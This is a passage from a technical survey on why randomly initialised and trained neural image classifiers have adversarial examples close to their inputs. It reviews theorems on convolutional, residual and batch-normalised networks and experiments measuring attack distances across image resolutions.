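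A fixed image x₀ is therefore just as likely to be near the boundary as a randomly rotated version. This lets Daniely apply the isoperimetric argument to the rotations without assuming anything about the data. If both labels are common enough among the rotations of x₀, almost every rotation has one of each label nearby.

For odd activations, those with σ(−t) = −σ(t) such as tanh, the two labels are automatically balanced. Reversing the sign of the image reverses the sign of the output, and when c is even this reversal is itself a rotation. The theorem requires that

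- c is even,
- all activations are odd, and
- the first layer is a random convolution whose filter distribution doesn't change under rotation, and whose filters are independent of all later layers.

There are no limits on the depth or on the widths of the layers. With probability at least 1 − 2exp(−τ²/32), either f(x₀) = 0 or an input with a different label exists within a distance of

τ ‖x₀‖ₛ / √(c − 2).

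Here ‖x₀‖ₛ is the spectral norm of the matrix whose columns are the pixels of x₀. It equals ‖x₀‖ if all pixels are multiples of one vector, and it can be as small as ‖x₀‖/√c if there are at least c positions. For a failure probability of 0.1, τ is 9.8, and an input with 256 channels and the smallest possible spectral norm has an adversarial example at a distance of at most 3.8% of ‖x₀‖.

Colour images fail the first condition because they have only three channels, which don't provide the many independent rotations the argument needs. Even if the formula applied to c = 3, it would give a distance of more than five times the length of the image, whereas replacing x₀ with −x₀ always flips the label at a distance of only twice the length.

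Networks whose first layer cuts the image into non-overlapping patches are an exception. We can then treat each patch as one position. A patch of 16×16 colour pixels has 768 numbers, which is even, and the distance is at most 35% of the image's length for a failure probability of 0.1. It is shorter if the patches differ a lot.

For ReLU, the theorem covers Gaussian filters and any fixed number of convolutional layers. The input and every hidden layer must have a number of channels much larger than the logarithm of the input dimension. This logarithm is 8 for a small colour image, so three channels are again too few. All pixel vectors must also have the same norm, which rules out images with both dark and bright pixels. Daniely also has to prove that the labels are balanced, and shows that each one covers at least a fraction 1/ln c of the rotations, so τ has to grow like ln c.

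### Adding pooling and skip connections after the first layer

The proof for odd activations extends to many other architectures because it requires only that the later layers are independent of the first layer's filters and that negating their input negates their output.

Sum and average pooling have the second property. They fit Daniely's definition of a layer, which is any matrix followed by an activation. Skip connections between later layers preserve the property, since the sum of two odd functions is odd. Attention without biases also has it, because reversing the sign of every input leaves the similarity scores unchanged and reverses the signs of the values that the layer averages.

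Max pooling breaks the symmetry because reversing the signs of its inputs doesn't always just reverse the sign of its output. For example, the largest of 1 and −3 is 1, but the largest of −1 and 3 is 3, not −1. Biases also break the symmetry. A skip connection from the raw image causes a different problem, because rotating the colours changes what it passes on. To fix this, the connection needs its own random layer with a rotation-invariant distribution.

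For ReLU networks, pooling weakens the proof that the labels are balanced. Suppose an image has 1,024 positions whose pixels are mutually perpendicular, and global average pooling follows a single ReLU layer with 1×1 patches. In the wide limit, the outputs for the image and a typical random rotation of it have a correlation of 0.998, so their labels differ in only about 2% of networks. The proof would need a new estimate for such cases.

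### Reaching the optimal distance with a Fourier decomposition

The distance in Daniely's result depends on the number of channels, so for most convolutional networks it is larger than ‖x‖/√n. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) shows that one gradient step finds an adversarial perturbation on the scale of ‖x‖/√n, using the three facts from the fully connected case.

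The main difficulty is bounding how much a random convolution can stretch its input. Its matrix has one row for every position and output channel, but relatively few independent entries, because all positions share the same filters. Standard bounds for random matrices are therefore too weak. Daniely and Mehalel split the input into waves of different frequencies. A convolution turns each wave into a wave of the same frequency, so the matrix splits into small blocks, one per frequency. The blocks are small enough for the standard bounds to work, and a union bound covers all of them at once. With high probability, the convolution therefore stretches no vector by more than a factor of 30.

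This limits how far a small perturbation can spread through the layers. The gradient also consists of many small entries, so a modest change in the slopes of the neurons has little effect on it. The gradient therefore stays nearly constant around the input.

For an input with N₀ positions and entries between −1 and 1, the theorem has these conditions:

- **Architecture.** The network has a fixed number of convolutional layers and one fully connected output layer. The image wraps around at its edges, and N₀ is large enough.
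- **Activation.** σ is twice continuously differentiable with σ(0) = 0 and bounded first and second derivatives. At every t, σ′(t)² + σ′(−t)² is at least some positive constant.
- **Channels.** Every layer, including the input, has at least a constant times ln N₀ channels and at most N₀. The number of channels can at most double from one layer to the next.

With probability at least 0.95, a gradient step of constant length then flips the label. If most entries of the input are not close to zero, the step length is of order ‖x‖/√n. GELU meets the condition on the activation because its slopes at t and −t add up to 1. ReLU isn't smooth enough, though Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that the result still holds for it. Tanh fails the condition because its slope goes to zero in both directions, but Daniely's result for odd activations covers it.

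Ordinary images also fall outside this theorem. Many networks go from 3 channels to 64 in the first layer, far more than double. The constant in front of ln N₀ is also so large that, for a 32×32 image, the proof's bound on the gradient is uninformative unless every layer has at least about 1,500 channels. The theorem allows at most 1,024, so it covers no image of that size, however many channels the image has. The constant for the step is similarly large. With GELU and a single convolutional layer, the proof bounds the step's norm by about 33,000, which is smaller than the input's norm only if the input has more than a billion entries.

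### The steepest point and the gradient at one input

The proofs above use the gradient at one input, while the Lipschitz constant depends on the steepest point. For fully connected ReLU networks without biases, scaled so that the output is of order 1 for inputs of length √n, Dirksen and colleagues found that the constant with respect to the ℓp norm is of order

- √(ln(eL)) for p between 1 and 2, and
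- n^(1/2 − 1/p) √(ln(eL)) for p from 2 to ∞.

L is the number of hidden layers, and their width must be at least of order nL⁶ ln(eL). For n = 3,072 and three hidden layers, the minimum width is about 4.7 million if the constant factor is 1.

At a fixed input, the ℓ2 length of the gradient is about 1 for a wide network of any fixed depth. At the steepest point, the gradient is longer by a factor of order √(ln(eL)), where L is the number of layers. This factor is only about 2.4 times larger at 100 layers than at 1. Dirksen and colleagues prove that no better proof could remove it. They compare the outputs at pairs of nearby points in many places, because the factor doesn't appear in the gradient at one fixed input.

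In ℓ1, the gap is of order √n, up to logarithmic factors. Different inputs activate different neurons, and n dimensions give enough freedom to find an input whose active neurons mostly contribute to the same entry of the gradient with the same sign.

Dirksen and colleagues prove that adding biases to the network can't lower its Lipschitz constant. For typical symmetric bias distributions, their upper bound on the constant replaces √(ln(eL)) with a term of order √L + √(ln m), where m is the width.

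The Lipschitz constant gives only a lower bound on the distance from x to the nearest adversarial example, which is |f(x)| divided by the constant, as described earlier. A large constant doesn't prove that an adversarial example is nearby, because the steep region may be far from x. The gradient at x gives a matching upper bound if the function is nearly linear around x. This argument, which works at finite width, shows that the ℓ2 distance is of the same order as |f(x)| for bias-free fully connected ReLU networks of fixed depth.

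### Which architectures have matching bounds

Montanari and Wu's theorem has no upper limit on width, so it also applies to Gaussian processes, including those for which De Palma and colleagues prove a lower bound. For fully connected ReLU networks, the lower and upper bounds therefore also agree in the infinite-width limit, up to logarithmic factors.

The upper bounds are for ℓ2, but they also imply bounds in other norms. A perturbation of constant ℓ2 length has ℓ1 length at most of order √n, which matches the ℓ1 lower bound. In a fully connected ReLU network, the gradient points in a random direction, so no entry of a gradient step is much larger than √(2 ln(2n)/n) times the step's ℓ2 length. The ℓ∞ distance is therefore at most of order √(ln n/n), while the lower bound is of order 1/√n.

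In the convolutional networks covered by Daniely and Mehalel's theorem, each layer increases the distance between two inputs by at most a constant factor. This also gives a matching lower bound on the size of adversarial perturbations, because a perturbation smaller than some constant can't change the output's sign unless the output was already unusually close to zero.

The table gives ℓ2 distances as a fraction of ‖x‖, for a fixed input and fixed depth. It omits constants and, except in the third row, logarithms. N_f is the number of positions left before flattening.

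| Random network without biases | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, ReLU | 1/√n | 1/√n |
| Convolutional, smooth ReLU-like activation, many channels | 1/√n | 1/√n |
| Convolutional, ReLU, many channels, pixels of equal length | 1/√n | (ln c)/√c |
| Convolutional, odd activations, average pooling or skip connections | depends on the weight variances | 1/√c |
| Convolutional, ReLU, skip connections or pooling | √(N_f/N₀)/√n | none |

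The first two rows therefore have proven upper and lower bounds that both scale as 1/√n. In the third row, the bounds match only if the number of positions stays fixed while the number of channels grows. Neither theorem about convolution gives an upper bound for a photograph with three colour channels in an ordinary convolutional ReLU network.

For random noise images, the older isoperimetric argument covers some of the missing cases. A network with odd activations and no biases gives each label to half of the sphere, apart from inputs where the output is exactly zero. It follows that 95% of inputs drawn uniformly from the sphere are within about 2/√n times their length of the boundary. This holds for any number of channels and with average pooling or skip connections anywhere in the network.

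## Input gradients at initialisation and the effect of skip connections

A single gradient step finds an adversarial example only if the gradient at the input is long enough. The existence proofs show that it is, separately for each type of network. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) calculates the gradient's average length for many architectures at once by counting paths through the network, without using the Gaussian limit.

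### Counting paths

A path is a chain of connections from one input value to the output. In a ReLU network, the derivative of the output with respect to an input value is a sum over the paths that start there. A path contributes the product of its weights if all its neurons are active, and zero otherwise. The theorem has five hypotheses, in which a neuron's in-degree is the number of connections into it:

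- **H1.** A ReLU follows every neuron after the input and is active with probability ½, independently of the weights.
- **H2.** The neurons form layers, and a path passes through each layer at most once.
- **H3.** Every weight has mean zero and variance 2/(in-degree), as in the standard "He initialisation".
- **H4.** Weights in different layers are independent.
- **H5.** Two different weights on connections out of the same neuron are uncorrelated.

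We square the derivative and average the result over the weights. Any two paths from the same input value separate at some neuron, where they continue along two uncorrelated weights with mean zero. The product of the two paths therefore averages to zero, and only the squares of single paths remain. Convolutions reuse weights, but two connections out of the same neuron always use different filter entries, so the argument still holds.

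Each neuron on a path contributes a factor of 2/(in-degree) from the weight and ½ from the ReLU, which multiply to 1/(in-degree). To add up these products over all paths, imagine a random walk that starts at the output and moves backwards, choosing among the incoming connections with equal probability. The product for a path is the probability that the walk follows it. Since the walk always ends at some input value, the probabilities add up to 1:

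E[‖∇f(x)‖₂²] = 1.

A network with more connections has more paths but smaller weights, and the two effects cancel exactly, so the result doesn't depend on the depth, the widths, the patch sizes or the input dimension n. H1 also places a ReLU after the output. Without that ReLU, the average is 2.

H1 is the only hypothesis that the initialisation doesn't guarantee, because a neuron's weights help determine whether it is active. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues treat H1 as a good approximation. If independent random weights connect the last hidden layer to the output, we don't need H1 to calculate the gradient's average squared length. We can instead use the sign-reversal argument from the previous section, applied to biases as well as weights. Each layer of ReLUs then halves the average.

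The theorem also needs a symmetry condition (S) to determine how the gradient is distributed over the input values. Under (S), the paths from every input value have the same collection of in-degrees. Each value then contributes 1/n to the gradient's squared length, so a typical derivative has size 1/√n. Fully connected networks and convolutional networks whose images wrap around at the edges satisfy (S). Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also include strided layers whose size is a multiple of the stride, but the patch width must be a multiple of the stride too. With 3×3 patches and a stride of 2, some pixels have four times as many paths as others, so their derivatives are typically twice as large.

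### Why vulnerability grows like √n

To first order, a perturbation η changes the output by ∇f(x)·η. If η has ℓp norm at most ε, the largest possible change is ε‖∇f(x)‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. If the gradient has n entries of typical size 1/√n, its ℓq norm is of order n^(1/q − 1/2).

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues fix the change allowed per pixel value at ε∞. The ℓp size of the perturbation can then be as large as ε∞n^(1/p), so the output can change by about

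ε∞ n^(1/p) × n^(1/q − 1/2) = ε∞√n

for every p. The table shows why this agrees with the adversarial distances from the previous sections. To first order, the distance is |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖_q, and |f(x)| stays of order 1 as n grows.

| Norm of the perturbation | Adversarial distance | Size allowed at a fixed change per pixel value |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | √n | n |
| ℓ2 | constant | √n |
| ℓ∞ | 1/√n | constant |

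In each row, the allowed size is √n times the distance, up to a constant. The boundary doesn't come closer in ℓ2 as the image gets larger, but the adversary has more values to change.

In a wide fully connected network without biases, the output has a standard deviation of 0.577 when the pixel values are uniform between 0 and 1 and the input gradient has length 1. Changing each pixel value of a 32×32 colour image by one 8-bit step (1/255) can then change the output by 0.17, which to first order flips the label in 24% of random networks. For a 224×224 image, the same step can change the output by 1.21, enough to flip the label in 96%.

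Goodfellow and colleagues predicted growth proportional to n because they didn't account for the weights shrinking like 1/√n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also reject explanations that blame high-dimensional data, because neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution increases, which should make higher-resolution images easier to classify robustly. In their experiments, the √n growth persisted after training unless regularisation was strong.

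### What the first-order argument leaves out

The length of the gradient at x doesn't measure how far from x the output stays nearly linear. A first-order estimate therefore wrongly predicts nearby adversarial examples in the very deep networks studied by Bartlett and colleagues, which with high probability give every input the same label and so have no adversarial examples.

The average can also be far from typical in deep networks of finite width, where the random scales of the gradient and output vary widely. *Characterizing Well-Behaved vs. Pathological Deep Neural Networks* (Labatie, 2018) proved that the typical sizes of the gradient and output fall slowly with depth, while a few networks with very large values keep the averages constant. For 200 layers of width 128, the typical squared gradient is about 2% of the average. Without biases, the output shrinks along with the gradient,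 so the first-order distance to the boundary doesn't change.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues state their main result for the cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of how badly the predicted probabilities fit the correct label. The loss gradient also depends on the network's confidence. With ten classes, it is about 90 times larger when all classes are equally likely than when the correct class has probability 99%. Multiplying the outputs by a constant can increase confidence this much without moving the decision boundary, so a small loss gradient doesn't prove that the network is robust.

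### Adding skip connections

The path-counting theorem excludes residual networks because a skip connection has a fixed weight of 1, while H3 requires random weights with mean zero. *Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2023) covers these networks with mean-field theory, which tracks the variances of outputs and gradients through very wide layers.

Their networks have L trainable layers of width m between a fixed random input matrix and a fixed random output matrix. The activation is ReLU or another function with one slope for positive inputs and one for negative inputs. In the residual version, each layer adds P relu(Wx + b) to its input x, where W and b are trainable and P is a fixed random matrix.

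Such a network is piecewise linear, so f(x) = J(x)x + a(x), where J(x) contains the gradients of the outputs. For a fixed x, and when m, n and the number of outputs are large, Kumano and colleagues show that the entries of J(x) are independent Gaussians with variance g^L/n. For ReLU,

- g = σ²/2 without skip connections, and
- g = 1 + σ²/2 with them,

where σ² is the weight variance multiplied by the width. This distribution doesn't depend on x, because a Gaussian with mean zero is equally likely to be positive or negative whatever its variance. In 10,000 random networks without skip connections, with ten layers of width 5,000, the distribution of one entry matched the prediction.

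The formula for g extends the path count. At each block, a path goes either through the weights, which contributes a factor of σ²/2, or around them along the skip connection, which contributes a factor of 1. Expanding (1 + σ²/2)^L gives one term for each combination of blocks whose weights a path can pass through.

Kumano and colleagues define the adversarial loss as the largest change in the output that a perturbation of size ε can cause. For a single output, their upper bounds are

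- ε g^(L/2) for ℓ2 perturbations, and
- ε √(2n/π) g^(L/2) for ℓ∞ perturbations.

With σ² = 2 and 20 layers, skip connections multiply both bounds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Without biases, the typical output grows by the same factor, so the decision boundary does not get closer. To first order, the distance to the boundary is the same as for a random linear classifier, with or without skip connections. De Palma and colleagues' lower bound doesn't change either, because adding kernels at a skip connection leaves M the same.

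The bounds are exact for sufficiently small perturbations. For larger ones, the derivation has a gap because it relies on the steepest gradient anywhere but uses the distribution of the gradient at a fixed input. The results of Dirksen and colleagues show that the steepest gradient can be longer than the gradient at a fixed input, especially in the norm that matters for ℓ1 attacks.

Kumano and colleagues tested the bounds on networks with three layers of width 40,000, no skip connections and 100 outputs. For input dimensions up to 1,000, the measured losses were close to the bounds. A few losses slightly exceeded the bounds, which the researchers attribute to the finite width. Most of their results hold well once the width exceeds about 1,000, but one of the ℓ2 bounds needs a width of about 10,000.

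### Why adversarial training can fail without skip connections

Adversarial training teaches a network to resist perturbations by including them in training. Kumano and colleagues consider a version that minimises the sum of the ordinary loss and the adversarial loss. Their analysis makes four assumptions:

- The upper bound can stand in for the adversarial loss.
- The training steps are infinitely small.
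- Up to some time T, much smaller than the width, the weights and biases remain independent Gaussians, though their variances can change.
- For the ordinary loss, gradients behave as if the backward pass used a fresh random copy of the weights.

The bound depends on the weights only through the sum of their squares, so minimising it shrinks every weight, much like weight decay. The variance σ² falls at a relative rate proportional to ε/m. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the rate is also proportional to √n.

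Without skip connections, this shrinkage can make the network untrainable. As a gradient travels back through L layers, its squared length is multiplied by (σ²/2)^L, which is 1 at the standard σ² = 2. If σ² falls by 10%, the factor is 0.35 for ten layers but 0.00003 for 100, so the early layers of the deeper network barely learn. The time before this happens is roughly proportional to m/L, where m is the width, so a network twice as deep must be about twice as wide to keep that time the same.

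With skip connections, the factor is (1 + σ²/2)^L, which can't fall below 1 however small the weights become. Gradients can instead start out too large, so the theorem for residual networks assumes that σ² is much smaller than 2 at initialisation. For 50 layers, keeping the factor below 10 requires σ² to be at most 0.094. Adversarial training then only lowers the factor towards 1.

Kumano and colleagues' main-text experiments all use networks without skip connections, trained on MNIST. In adversarial training with an ℓ∞ perturbation size of 0.3, a 20-layer network of width 256 could not fit the training data, but one of width 512 could. Ordinary training reached high accuracy at every depth and width they tried. The theory does not predict the boundary between success and failure, because T isn't known in advance, but they found that T = 160 fits their results.

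They also tracked σ² in ten-layer networks of width 1,000 and 2,000. The measurements agreed with the theory, but σ² fell by no more than about 0.1% over 2,000 training steps, so they test the predicted rate only at the very start of training, long before a ten-layer network would lose its gradients.

Smaller weights alone don't make a network more robust. Shrinking every weight in a ReLU network without biases or skip connections reduces the adversarial loss by scaling down the output, but it doesn't change any predicted label. Any increase in the distance to the decision boundary has to come from the ordinary loss, which limits how far the outputs can shrink.

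The same caution applies to the finding that adversarial training reduces a network's capacity. Kumano and colleagues measure capacity with the Fisher–Rao norm and predict that it falls by a fraction proportional to L/m per unit of time. In the case they analyse, without biases or skip connections, this norm equals L² times the squared length of the output, so its decline reflects the shrinking output and doesn't show that the network can represent fewer functions.

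Evidence is mixed on whether width improves robustness after full training. Kumano and colleagues found that it helped fully connected networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but they cite experiments with wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 in which greater width did not necessarily help. They suggest that width preserves capacity but makes the output less stable under perturbations, and that which effect is stronger depends on the data and the architecture.

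### Depth, batch normalisation and sensitivity to noise

Depth and skip connections change how much a network's outputs differ between inputs, but not the first-order distance to the boundary at a given input. Labatie uses normalised sensitivity to measure how much a network amplifies small random noise relative to the variation between inputs. It equals 1 if the network only rescales its input. To first order, the effect of random noise on the output is proportional to the gradient's length, so when sensitivity is high, a small adversarial perturbation can change the output by as much as switching to a different image.

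Labatie proves that sensitivity always increases with depth in ReLU networks without skip connections or normalisation. In the infinite-width kernel, the gradient keeps its length while the angle between two inputs shrinks to about 3π/L at depth L, so the sensitivity grows in proportion to L. Labatie's simulations of 200 layers of width 512 are consistent with this. The increase per layer kept shrinking, and the variation between inputs collapsed towards a single direction.

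Skip connections slow this collapse. If s = σ²/2, a residual block changes the correlation between two outputs from ρ to

(ρ + sΨ(ρ)) / (1 + s).

When the angle is small, the block reduces it by s/(1 + s) times as much as an ordinary layer does. At σ² = 2 this factor is one half, so 100 blocks have about the same effect as 50 ordinary layers.

Batch normalisation has the opposite effect in networks without skip connections. After normalisation, a neuron's values over the data have mean zero and variance 1. The ReLU is active half the time, so it halves the squared noise. It reduces the variance of the signal further, to ½ − 1/(2π) = 0.341, because part of the signal becomes a positive mean shared by all inputs. The next normalisation removes this mean and scales the variance back up to 1, which multiplies the squared noise by 1/0.341. Each layer therefore increases it by a factor of

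0.5 / 0.341 = π/(π − 1) ≈ 1.467.

*A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (Yang et al., 2019) derives this factor for the squared gradient in very wide networks with large batches. The derivation assumes that gradients behave as if the backward pass used independently drawn weights, and that deep in the network all pairs of inputs in a batch become equally correlated. Simulations with layers of width 1,000 matched the theory. Under the same assumptions, gradients grow exponentially with depth for every non-constant activation function. Changing the weight variance doesn't prevent this growth, because normalisation cancels the change.

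Labatie finds exponential growth even when batch normalisation's mean and variance are fixed, as they are once a network is in use, so the growth doesn't depend on batch normalisation mixing information between images. Dividing each channel by its own standard deviation amplifies directions in which the data vary little, along with the noise in them.

Labatie proves that when batch normalisation is combined with skip connections, sensitivity grows only like a power of the depth instead of exponentially, and simulations with 500 blocks of two layers each confirmed this. The growth is slower because each block adds a normalised signal of roughly constant variance to a running total, so the l-th block supplies only about 1/(l + 1) of the total variance. *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks* (2020) likewise proves that normalisation shrinks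 a block's contribution by a factor of order √depth at initialisation.

The table gives rough infinite-width estimates for 100 ReLU layers, with σ² = 2 where there is no normalisation. Each residual block contains one layer, and the inputs are perpendicular and have equal length.

| Random network | Growth with depth | Sensitivity at 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| No skip connections or normalisation | L | 17 |
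| Skip connections | L | 9 |
| Batch normalisation | 1.21^L | 200 million |
| Both | L^0.23 | 2.6 |

Training can quickly change these values. Yang and colleagues observed that after one training step, gradient sizes in batch-normalised networks varied far less between layers, provided the gradients weren't large enough at the start to cause numerical problems.

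## Attacks measured on random and trained networks

Several groups have attacked real networks to see whether the predicted distances appear in practice and whether they survive training.

### What an attack can measure

*The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono et al., 2026) points out that computing the exact distance from an input to a network's decision boundary is NP-hard. Experiments therefore rely on attacks, which search near an input for another input that the network labels differently. The distances they measure are upper bounds on the true distance, because a better attack might find a closer input.

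Attacks that regularly succeeded inside the guaranteed radius would refute the guarantee for the network being attacked. This was never likely, because the published radii are hundreds of times smaller than the typical distance for a random linear classifier. Testing how the distance scales with n is more informative, but an attack that gets weaker as n grows would make the distance appear to grow faster than it does.

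Attacks can also fail for numerical reasons. Many follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which in a two-class network is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to its current label. If one output exceeds the other by 18, 1 − p is about 0.000000015, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds p to exactly 1. The computed gradient is then zero and the attack stalls. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analyses such errors and reduces them by rescaling the outputs before computing the loss, which changes no labels. Standard random networks typically have outputs of order 1, so they rarely have this problem. Trained networks can have much larger outputs, so an attack that stalls can make training look more protective than it is.

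### Random networks

De Palma and colleagues attacked four ReLU architectures with random weights:

- a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons,
- a convolutional network with four 3×3 layers of 128 channels,
- a network in the style of LeNet, an early image classifier, with four such layers, two rounds of 2×2 average pooling and two fully connected layers of 512 neurons, and
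- a residual network with three blocks of 32, 64 and 128 channels.

The experiments attacked 200 random networks at each input size, each at 10 random colour images with pixel values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They ran three or four attack algorithms per norm, with various settings, and kept the smallest perturbation that changed the label.

Once the input dimension n reached about 100, roughly that of a 6×6 colour image, the median distances followed the predicted scaling. They grew like √n in ℓ1, stayed constant in ℓ2 and shrank like 1/√n in ℓ∞. As a fraction of the input's norm, the distance fell like 1/√n in all three norms. The four architectures gave consistent results.

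The experiments differ from the theorem's setting in several ways, most of which should matter little for the scaling. The networks have two outputs instead of one, and the larger output determines the label. In the infinite-width limit, the difference between the outputs is again a Gaussian process with the same M. The attacks must also keep every pixel value between 0 and 1. For a random linear classifier with n = 3,072, this constraint rules out the best ℓ1 attack, which changes a single value by about 6. The attack has to change about 14 values instead, but the total change rises only to about 7.

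The residual network departs furthest from the theorem's assumptions because it uses strides of 2 and places its ReLUs differently. As explained earlier, these changes raise M by at most a fixed factor, whatever the image size. A fixed factor can shift the measured curves but can't change their slope, so an experiment on scaling wouldn't detect it.

The fully connected network also departs from the infinite-width limit because it is narrow. The earlier finite-width estimate, M ≈ √2(1 + √(n/m)), grows with n if the width m stays at 100, and reaches about 9 at n = 3,072 for a single hidden layer. If it described the actual distance, the boundary would get closer in ℓ2 as n grew. The measured distances didn't show this, which suggests that the estimate is too pessimistic. They agree with the exact result for bias-free networks, where the first-order distance has the same distribution at every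 width.

Theorems give matching upper and lower bounds for fully connected networks. The measurements add more for the residual and LeNet-style networks, because no theorem gives an upper bound for them on ordinary three-channel images. Each successful attack proves that a particular network has an adversarial example at the measured distance, and for these architectures the attacks are the main evidence that the boundary is this close.

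### The same residual network after training

De Palma and colleagues then trained the residual network on two binary tasks. The MNIST task was to separate odd digits from even ones. The CIFAR-10 task was to separate airplanes, birds, deer, frogs and ships from automobiles, cats, dogs, horses and trucks. They used neither batch normalisation nor dropout, and attacked the network's predicted label whether or not it was correct. The table compares the median ℓ1 distances with those for random networks.

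| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| Test accuracy | 99.4% | 82.5% |
| Distance for random images | smaller than before training | smaller than before training |
| Distance for training and test images | almost unchanged | about three times smaller |

The distance to the boundary therefore kept the same order of magnitude after training, but it became noticeably smaller on photographs. Numerical errors in the attacks can't explain this decrease, because they would make the distances look larger, but they could hide a small decrease on MNIST.

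The researchers suggest that the difference comes from the data. Digits fill the image in a similar way and have a uniform black background, so a network can more easily keep them far from the boundary, while photographs vary in background, scale and angle. This explanation fits their 2018 experiment on black-and-white digits, where, after training, the boundary was also farther from digits than from random inputs. But it doesn't explain why the boundary came closer to random images on both datasets.

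They also point to overfitting. The CIFAR-10 networks are 16.3 percentage points less accurate on test images than on training images, so they may rely on noise-like signals that a small perturbation can change. This is plausible, but the experiment can't separate overfitting from the effect of the data, because the networks trained on varied photographs are also the ones that overfit. Training on different amounts of CIFAR-10 data would be a better test.

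A third suggestion is that gradient descent finds less robust networks than Bayesian inference does. That may explain some of the decrease on CIFAR-10, but it does not by itself explain the difference between the datasets, since both sets of networks were trained using Adam with the same learning rate.

De Palma and colleagues also tested whether the share of images within a given distance of the boundary grows in proportion to that distance. They expected this because the theorem's failure probability is proportional to the radius. They attacked 250 trained networks on 20 images each. For random images, the relationship was nearly linear except at the highest percentiles. For real images, it also departed from linearity at the lowest percentiles, because the networks were usually confident and few images lay very close to the boundary.

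This is only weak evidence for the Gaussian theory, because a random linear classifier gives nearly the same line (within 8% up to the median). Many other functions whose outputs are spread smoothly around zero would too.

### Enlarged images

Testing how the input dimension n affects trained networks requires changing n while keeping the task the same. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying each pixel into a block. They trained one convolutional network for each combination of image size and adversarial training strength. All the networks had eight convolutional layers and the same number of parameters. For larger images, they spaced out the filter entries so that each filter covered the same part of the picture.

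After ordinary training, the average ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient on test images still grew like √n, as at initialisation. An attack limited to changes of 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fifth of one 8-bit step, could also flip the labels of a growing share of images. Accuracy was the same at every size. Stronger adversarial training slowed the growth and eventually stopped it, and accuracy fell little until the growth had almost disappeared.

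Enlarging an image this way adds no information, which is both a strength and a weakness of the design. A network for the large images could average each block and then apply the network for the small ones. Its ℓ∞ distance would stay the same at every size, and its ℓ2 distance would grow like √n. So a network whose vulnerability doesn't grow with image size always exists, but ordinary training doesn't find it. Adversarial training did about as well as such a network, since the trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability was the same at every size.

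Because this design can't show what happens when higher resolution brings real detail, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also took about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 classes and compared them at 256 pixels per side and at smaller sizes. Vulnerability again grew with image size. The extra detail helped only with adversarial training, which this time achieved a better trade-off on the full-size photographs than on the shrunken ones.

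They also found that loss gradients behaved very differently on training and test images. After about 50 passes through the data, the gradients on training images kept shrinking and no longer depended on n, even without adversarial training. On test images, they grew and scaled like √n. The researchers suggest that networks tend to return to their gradient properties at initialisation away from the training images.

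Part of this difference may come from confidence. If a network assigns a probability close to 1 to the correct label of a training image, the loss gradient is close to zero at every image size, even if the output gradients still grow like √n. Confidence can't explain all of it, because the share of test images whose labels an attack could flip also rose late in training, and confidence alone doesn't affect which labels flip. Stopping training early, when the test loss was lowest, made the networks less vulnerable but slightly less accurate.

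### Photographs at several resolutions

The CIFAR-10 experiments used small networks by current standards. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) tested larger ones on images shrunk to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. Its three datasets contained photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated pictures for which the network had to identify the generator. Combining the four image sizes and three datasets with four architectures and four training methods (ordinary training and three defences) gave 192 networks.

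For each network, they measured the mean squared change per pixel value enough to flip the classification of 90% of the correctly classified images. For the most robust network at each image size, this change fell between 64 and 400 pixels by a factor of about 6 on food pictures and more than 20 on generated pictures. They conclude that adversarial examples get easier to construct as dimension increases.

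However, this measure would also fall by a factor of 39 if the ℓ2 distance stayed constant, because the same total change would be spread over 39 times as many values. The table converts their results for undefended networks into ℓ2 distances.

| Network | Food, 64 pixels | Food, 400 pixels | Generated, 64 pixels | Generated, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
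| ResNet-50 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| EfficientNet | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| CLIP with a small classifier | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

The ℓ2 distance grew in six of the eight cases and shrank in two, always by a factor of less than 3. As a fraction of the image's norm, it fell by factors between 2.5 and 12, compared with the 6.25 that the 1/√n scaling predicts. For random inputs and a random linear classifier, the corresponding 90% distance is 0.95 at every size. The scaling for random networks is therefore a rough guide to these much larger trained networks, but individual networks differ from it by a factor of two or more.

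The CLIP results need particular care because that network first resizes every image to 224×224, so its first layer receives the same number of values whatever the image's original resolution.

Adversarial training increased the distances but, unlike in the experiment with enlarged CIFAR-10 images, didn't remove the dependence on resolution. For ResNet-50 on food images, the ℓ2 distance rose from 2.0 at 64 pixels to 5.2 at 400, but the mean squared change allowed per pixel value still fell by a factor of 5.6. One possible reason is that each training perturbation stopped growing once it changed the predicted label, so the strength of the training depended on how fragile the network already was.

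Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also tested whether real images are spread out enough for the isoperimetric argument to explain the trend. They estimated the volume of a box around each class and found that it shrinks at least exponentially with n. The classes are so concentrated that the bound on the probability of an adversarial example falls below zero, which makes it uninformative. At 96×96 pixels, they probably underestimated the volume, because they used only about 30,000 altered copies of images to measure a box in 27,648 dimensions. But the bound is already uninformative at 32×32, where the estimate is much more reliable. This result weakens explanations based only on the geometry of the data, though the researchers leave open how much the networks themselves contribute.

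### Width after training

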